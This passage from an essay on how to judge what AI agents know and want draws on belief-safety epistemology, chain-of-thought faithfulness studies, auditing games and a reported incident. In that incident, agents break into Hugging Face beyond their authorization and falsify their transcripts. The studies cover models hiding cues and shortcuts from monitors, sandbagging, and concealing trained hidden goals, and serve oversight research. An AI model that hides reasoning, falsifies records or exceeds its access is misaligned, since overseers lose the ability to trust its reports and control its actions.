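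Other beliefs are safe but not sensitive. Suppose an agent reads the city's reliable traffic feed and believes that nobody has replaced it with a perfect imitation. The agent would believe this even if somebody had, so the belief isn't sensitive. It is still safe, provided that such a fraud is far-fetched. From "the bridge is closed", the agent can deduce that it isn't reading a fake notice about an open bridge. But if knowledge requires sensitivity, the agent can know that the bridge is closed without knowing what it deduced. Most philosophers find that hard to accept. It violates closure, the principle that we know what we deduce from what we know, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* describes as the default view. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* counts the ability to keep this principle as the main advantage of safety.

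### Testing a machine

We can only speculate about what Smith would have believed if things had been different, but an engineer can copy an agent into a simulated city and find out. Suppose one agent relies on the inherited list and another on the city's notices:

| Change | Agent that relies on the list | Agent that relies on the notices |
|---|---|---|
| The fact: the city reopens the bridge and announces it | still answers "closed" | answers "open" |
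| The cue: the engineer deletes the bridge from the list | stops answering "closed" | still answers "closed" |
| The source: the engineer sends a false notice that the bridge is open | still answers "closed" | answers "open" |

In the last row, the agent that relies on the list is right and the other is wrong. But the wrong answer is the better sign, because it shows that that agent's belief depends on a normally reliable source.

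The engineer can test for sensitivity by changing the fact, but to test for safety, the engineer has to make many small changes to the situation and see how often the agent's belief is false. Suppose the bridge is closed in 50 of 1,000 runs. The agent answers "closed" in all 50, and also in 19 of the 950 runs where the bridge is open. It is wrong in only 2% of the runs where the bridge is open, which suggests that its belief is sensitive. But 19 of its 69 "closed" answers are false (about 28%), which suggests that the belief is not safe. These percentages are only a rough guide, because sensitivity and safety both concern the situations most like the actual one, and the engineer has to decide which those are.

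Changing the fact is harder when the model learned it in training. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that once training is over, new changes in the world can't affect the answers of a model that relies only on its training. If France moved its capital tomorrow, such a model would keep answering "Paris". That doesn't show that the model is ignorant of the capital today, because if France had moved it a century ago, the training text would have been different. A proper test would require changing the text and retraining the model, which is far too expensive for a single fact.

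Reynolds's point is a good reason to doubt the model's answer about recent facts. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it with a calibrated instrument, and a language model can produce it because similar numbers are common in reports of this kind. Both sentences may be true, but only the laboratory's would have been different if the sample had contained a different amount of lead. Reynolds therefore assesses the model together with any records, tools and sensors it uses.

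### Where the tests go wrong

An agent with a second way to reach its answer can fail the sensitivity test even though it knows the answer. Suppose it has read the city's notice, but would have guessed "closed" from the list if no notice had come. It would then have believed the bridge was closed even if the bridge had been open. Nozick dealt with this by comparing only situations in which the agent uses the same method. An engineer can do the same by deleting the list before reopening the bridge. Ward and colleagues' acceptance test is inconclusive in a similar case, where an agent has two reasons for the same detour.

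Saul Kripke raised a more famous objection in the 1980s. *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, by Adams and Clarke, discusses a version in which Peg is looking at a red barn, and people can fake barns of any colour except red. If there were no red barn in front of her, Peg wouldn't believe that there was one. But if there were no barn at all, she might be looking at a white fake, and would take it for a barn. If knowledge requires sensitivity, Peg can know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn, which seems absurd.

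Suppose that, in the bridge case, pranksters can fake flood warnings but not the city's repair notices, and the agent believes both kinds of message. When it reads a genuine repair notice, its belief that the bridge is closed for repairs is sensitive, but its belief that the bridge is closed may not be. If the bridge were open, a prankster might have sent a flood warning, and the agent would still believe the bridge was closed.

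Adams and Clarke reply that Peg's method is to recognise the look of a red barn, and that this method would never lead her to mistake a white fake for a barn. They expect the complaint that this defines methods too narrowly just to rescue Nozick. They answer that such narrow methods exist, since even a stickleback has to recognise its rivals by a red marking. For a machine, we can sometimes check how narrow the methods are. We have a reason to count two methods if the agent verifies the city's signature on repair notices and handles flood warnings separately, but not if it accepts any message containing the word "closed". In that second case, the absurd result returns.

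Safety has counterexamples too. Suppose the bridge's camera nearly always shows an old recording of a lowered barrier, which the agent takes for a live picture. Today the live picture comes through for a minute, and the agent sees a repair crew beside a clock with the right time. It seems to know that the bridge is closed, although it could very easily have held the same belief falsely. Some philosophers conclude that knowledge doesn't require safety, while others would say that seeing the clock gave the agent a different method of forming the belief.

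Neither condition is much use for mathematics as it stands. 7 is prime in every possible situation, so a program that answers "yes" whenever it is asked if a number is prime can't falsely believe that 7 is prime. The engineer has to change the question instead of the fact, and would find the program's error by asking about 8, which it would wrongly call prime.

### Irrelevant cues

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built neural networks that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed in 2021 that such networks relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of an image. The X-rays of people with and without COVID-19 had come from different places, so anything that distinguished the places also helped predict the diagnosis. The networks did very well on new images from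 the same collections, so more tests of that kind would have missed the problem. Tests on images from other hospitals exposed it, because the networks did much worse on them.

In a more recent case, a language model that reviewed loan applications also wrote out reasons for its decisions. For *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented applications. The model first summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the sign of an applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time.

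With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and it almost never set off the monitor. To find out how it scored so high, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The model's score fell sharply, so its decisions had depended on nationality.

In one application, a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses asked to borrow $5,000. The model's summary counted her finances in her favour. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the model wrote that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. The tone of the summary determined the model's decision. Someone who read only the first summary and saw that the decision was right would probably have credited the model with knowing that she could afford the loan.

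The model's written reasons didn't show what its decision depended on, but it may not have been trying to hide anything. Smith and colleagues consider two explanations: it could have planned to get information past the monitor, or it could have learned a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly. They think a reflex is more likely because the task was so narrow. One run of the original experiment supports them. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality in the summary without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it.

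### Reasons that models leave out

Many recent models write out a "chain of thought", often thousands of words long, before they answer. It looks like a record of their reasons, and researchers have tested whether it is one by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open models, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. There were 10,276 such cases, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

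| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better.

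Young extended a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that models acknowledged hints much less often, at rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for the same model and only 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. All three studies found that models often omit their reasons, but no single figure for how often they do so is very useful without the details of the test.

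People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young takes this gap as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised. But they may have left out the hint simply because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask what had influenced them.

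All of Young's hints led to wrong answers. The problem may be worse for correct answers. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern is common, interpreters will find the real reason less often when the answer is right, and they are also less likely to look for it then.

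Models also leave out reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, including in models trained to reason, although those models were unfaithful less often. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. A dispatcher who asks two copies of the agent opposite leading questions and gets a "yes" from both should therefore distrust their reasons as well as their answers.

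### How training can hide the reason

Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to mention a cue that influenced its answer. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions where a cue in the prompt showed which wrong answer would earn the reward. By the end of training, 88% of the responses exploited a cue without mentioning it. The figure was 6% when the researchers first taught the model to acknowledge a cue's influence. The model still used the cues, but it mentioned their influence 94% of the time.

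OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warned that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning does not stop most of its misbehaviour and leads it to hide its intent.

Google found the same thing by accident. In one small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while shortcut-related features became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at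 the start, so applying the penalty to the reasoning was probably responsible.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged the model by the words it used would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

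### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can easily leave a hint out of its written reasoning because it can use the hint in a single step. The agent can also answer "Is North Bridge closed?" in a single step, so its written reasoning on that question is weak evidence of why it answered as it did. On harder problems, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, because it can do only a limited amount of computing for each piece of text.

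METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that found written reasoning is more faithful when a model can't do the task without it. In one experiment, models had to solve difficult problems in biology, chemistry or physics while making their reasoning look like it was about one of the other subjects. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could hide the real subject from a monitor.

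Models are also bad at controlling their reasoning when instructed to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports on tests of more than 13 models with instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied in their reasoning less than 10% of the time, and they did worse on harder tasks. GPT-5.2 flagged its own use of a forbidden word, then used the word four more times.

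This may not last. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at controlling its reasoning, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this newer model can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers.

An interpreter can check whether a particular answer depended on the reasoning that came before it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. If the delivery agent plans the same route after an engineer deletes half its reasoning, the deleted half probably had little effect on the route.

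A model's reasoning may be hard to interpret even when the model can't reach an answer without it. The loan model needed its summary to decide, but the monitor read every summary and missed what the tone conveyed.

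## Combining the four kinds of evidence

An agent's route, notes, map and answers can all mislead the dispatcher in the same way, so having all four isn't automatically better than having one. The value of each piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under its rivals. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine these comparisons.

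### The bridge case in numbers

Suppose the dispatcher considers three explanations:

- **K**: the agent learned of Monday's closure.
- **R**: it follows the old toll rule and has heard nothing about the closure.
- **N**: neither.

All the numbers here are illustrative. The dispatcher starts by giving K a probability of 0.3, R 0.3 and N 0.4, then sees the agent avoid the bridge. This was 95% likely if K or R is true, but only 5% likely if N is. By Bayes's rule,

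P(K | detour) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.59 ≈ 0.48.

The dispatcher repeats the calculation for each new piece of evidence, starting from the latest probabilities:

| Evidence | Likelihood if K | If R | If N | Probability of K afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids the bridge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| It has the note "avoid North Bridge" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
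| It says "closed" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Told that the bridge has reopened, it uses it again | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The detour makes K more likely only because it almost rules out N; K and R remain equally likely. The note makes K less likely, since an agent with the toll rule is more likely to have that exact line in its file. An agent that had read the city's notice might have written "closed until 14 May" instead. The answer slightly favours K. After all three pieces of evidence, the dispatcher's best guess would be only slightly better than chance.

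The message about the reopening makes the biggest difference because K and R predict opposite reactions to it. If the dispatcher had skipped the note and the answer and sent the message straight after seeing the detour, K would still have reached 0.87. If the agent had received the message last, as in the table, but kept to the detour, K would have fallen to 0.12.

The result depends on the dispatcher's guess that an agent with the toll rule would go back to the bridge only 10% of the time. Such an agent might take "the bridge has reopened" as an instruction to use it. If it went back 30% of the time, K would reach only 0.78. An operator could replace the guess with a measurement by running copies of the agent, some with only the city's notice and others with only the toll rule, and counting how many of each return to the bridge. A fuller calculation would include a fourth explanation, that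 the agent has both the notice and the toll rule.

Bayes's rule divides probability only among the explanations on the list. A dispatcher who had never heard of the toll would leave out R and be more than 99.9% sure of K after the first three pieces of evidence.

### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying likelihoods like this assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose the agent's answer, its map and its message to customers all call the bridge "closed". If the dispatcher counts these as three separate pieces of evidence, each as strong as the answer, the probability of K rises to 0.80 before anyone mentions a reopening. But if a program copied the word from the answer into the map and the message, anyone who had seen the answer could have predicted the other two, whether K or R was true, and the probability of K should stay at 0.55.

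To avoid this mistake, the dispatcher should ask how likely each new piece of evidence is given the explanation *and* the evidence already counted. That is often hard to estimate for an agent built on a language model, which may read its notes before planning a route and read the plan before answering questions. One wrong line in the notes can lead to a detour, a map and an answer that all agree. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are separate, for example if a mail server that the agent can't alter recorded that the city's notice arrived.

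### Auditing games

People who interpret real AI systems seldom find out whether their attributions were right. They can find out in an auditing game, where one team trains a model to have a secret and another team has to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams, with different kinds of access, to investigate a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

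Human teams can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

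| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and many answers that a helper model began and the model finished | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many examples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many texts for the model to continue outside any conversation | 58.0% |

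More access did not reliably improve results. Five tools for reading or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On models trained more effectively not to confess, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Pushing activations towards honesty hurt results because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those faults.

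In some of the failures, the investigator did not think of the right explanation. One group of models became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which the investigator rarely discovered by chatting. When it had the models write the user's side of conversations, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to test how the models treated people from different companies, and it then succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In a similar test, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that detection depended heavily on what the auditors knew beforehand.

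Even a benchmark's answer key can be doubtful, because a model may not show the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than Qwen3-14B did without that training. Only seven did. An investigator who found no hidden behaviour in one of the other six might have been right. This problem probably concerns the benchmark's smaller models, since Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

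### Suspecting harmless models

An auditor that expects to find a secret will usually report one, whether or not it exists. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers and had to either describe the model's hidden goal or conclude that it had none. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly cleared an untrained Llama model in only 8% of trials, despite having 50 answers to read. It typically described an imaginary goal of maximising user engagement. Even if this auditor also reported a goal in every model that had one, by Bayes's rule its report would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 50% to only 52%. Under two other sets of model instructions, the auditor cleared the untrained model about half the time.

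People also suspect harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A small team of investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that the only model fit for release was one of the underperformers.

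A probe had correctly picked out that underperformer, but the investigators didn't trust it. They had reason to be wary, because probes of the same kind also responded to harmless habits such as overusing double negatives. The investigators also became suspicious of a harmless small model that the opposing team had padded to look larger, because its ordinary mistakes seemed odd for a model of its apparent size.

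In a second phase, the investigators could train the models. Training the missed underperformer on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the investigators raised their probability that it was underperforming from 25% to 96%. The rival explanations predicted different reactions to this training, as they did to the message about the reopened bridge. But the same training also improved some harmless models, and the investigators ran out of time to try it on every model, so they still classified only two of the five correctly. Their percentages may exaggerate their confidence, because to win they had to assign every underperformer a probability of at least 90%.

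Success at finding planted secrets may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd things that models do without special training. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30. Another AI had to predict whether such changes would affect the behaviour. It did no better with any of three decoders that had helped in auditing games than with the transcript alone.

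The decoders' output usually included both the cue and the behaviour, but hardly ever a link between them. For the changes that affected behaviour, descriptions from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This fits Šekrst and Geld's warning that a description can identify a state without explaining what that state does.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents

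In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Unlike the players of an auditing game, the researchers had no known answer to check their conclusions against.

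OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. This gave them evidence from the agents' behaviour, their products and the written part of their memory. They could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

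In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An early automated search for deception had missed all of the falsification. Most transcripts were also missing small parts of the agent's activity.

Having two sets of records let the investigators check one against the other. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. This is good evidence that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents involved, but weaker evidence that any particular line in a transcript is true.

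### When AI analysts disagree

Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there were other errors that nobody caught.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one episode, an agent proposed a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project and described it as innocuous. METR considered the first analyst's account substantially misleading because it did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh. It argued that the other agents on the board had approved the change and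 that, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too.

The analysts disagree partly about what the agent believed. If it thought the owner had agreed, the bland description might have been just careless. The board's approval is weak evidence about what it thought, because the other agents had no right to consent on the owner's behalf. A message that the agent could have mistaken for the owner's permission would be relevant. The agent's use of access it had no right to is also relevant, and makes METR's harsher reading more plausible than either analyst's.

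Asking a third analyst based on the same model might not help much. Suppose each analyst mistakes deception for innocent behaviour 30% of the time. Two independent analysts would both make this mistake in 9% of cases, but two with the same blind spot could both make it in 30%. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were Sol themselves, which was a particular reason for caution about Sol. The investigators noticed no case of an analyst lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

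An analyst's reading can also be the better one. One agent wrote that an option would be "less suspicious", and METR listed this among possible attempts to avoid detection by people. An analyst argued from the surrounding text that the agent was thinking of an automatic filter. The analyst may well have been right, because the agents often considered automatic checks in their reasoning and rarely considered human observers.

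### What the agents knew and wanted

METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised that they were doing something outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The belief was true, and their instructions gave them good reason to hold it. Some of their actions also fit this belief. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and a few others held back from particular steps. However, the investigators checked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the evidence does not justify saying that all 700 knew. A separate search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

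The agents also falsely believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They had concluded this from a paper about the test, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Their belief was therefore not knowledge, but it explains why they worked so hard to falsify their records. An interpreter who assumed the agents knew there was no such check would have to look for another motive, such as hiding from human investigators. In the cases METR saw, whenever agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to fool the scorer.

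The agents showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, although it would have given them away to any scorer that read it. METR isn't sure why, but some agents seem to have assumed that nobody would read it. If so, they had little reason to tailor it to a reader, which makes it somewhat better evidence of their beliefs. It may still have been incomplete, as models' written reasoning often is.

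To study motives, an analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Getting access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
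| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that about 60 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. METR thinks these motives were often hard to tell apart, since both would lead an agent to search private files. Wanting to understand the scorer better explains what many of the agents did, because they were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Others had only a vague hope of finding something interesting to share. For them, there may be no definite answer to which motive came first, which is a minor example of the indeterminacy that troubles interpretationists.

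METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer, and warns that nobody had time to check the labels in detail. It calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings about simpler incidents, which people could investigate by hand. Readers outside OpenAI have even less evidence, because the company allowed METR to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning.

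With access to the main model, the investigators could have tried to distinguish between the two leading motives. They could have restored an agent to the moment before it joined the attack, given it a full description of the scorer it expected, and watched what it did. An agent that only wanted to understand the scorer should have lost interest in Hugging Face, while one looking for solutions should have carried on.
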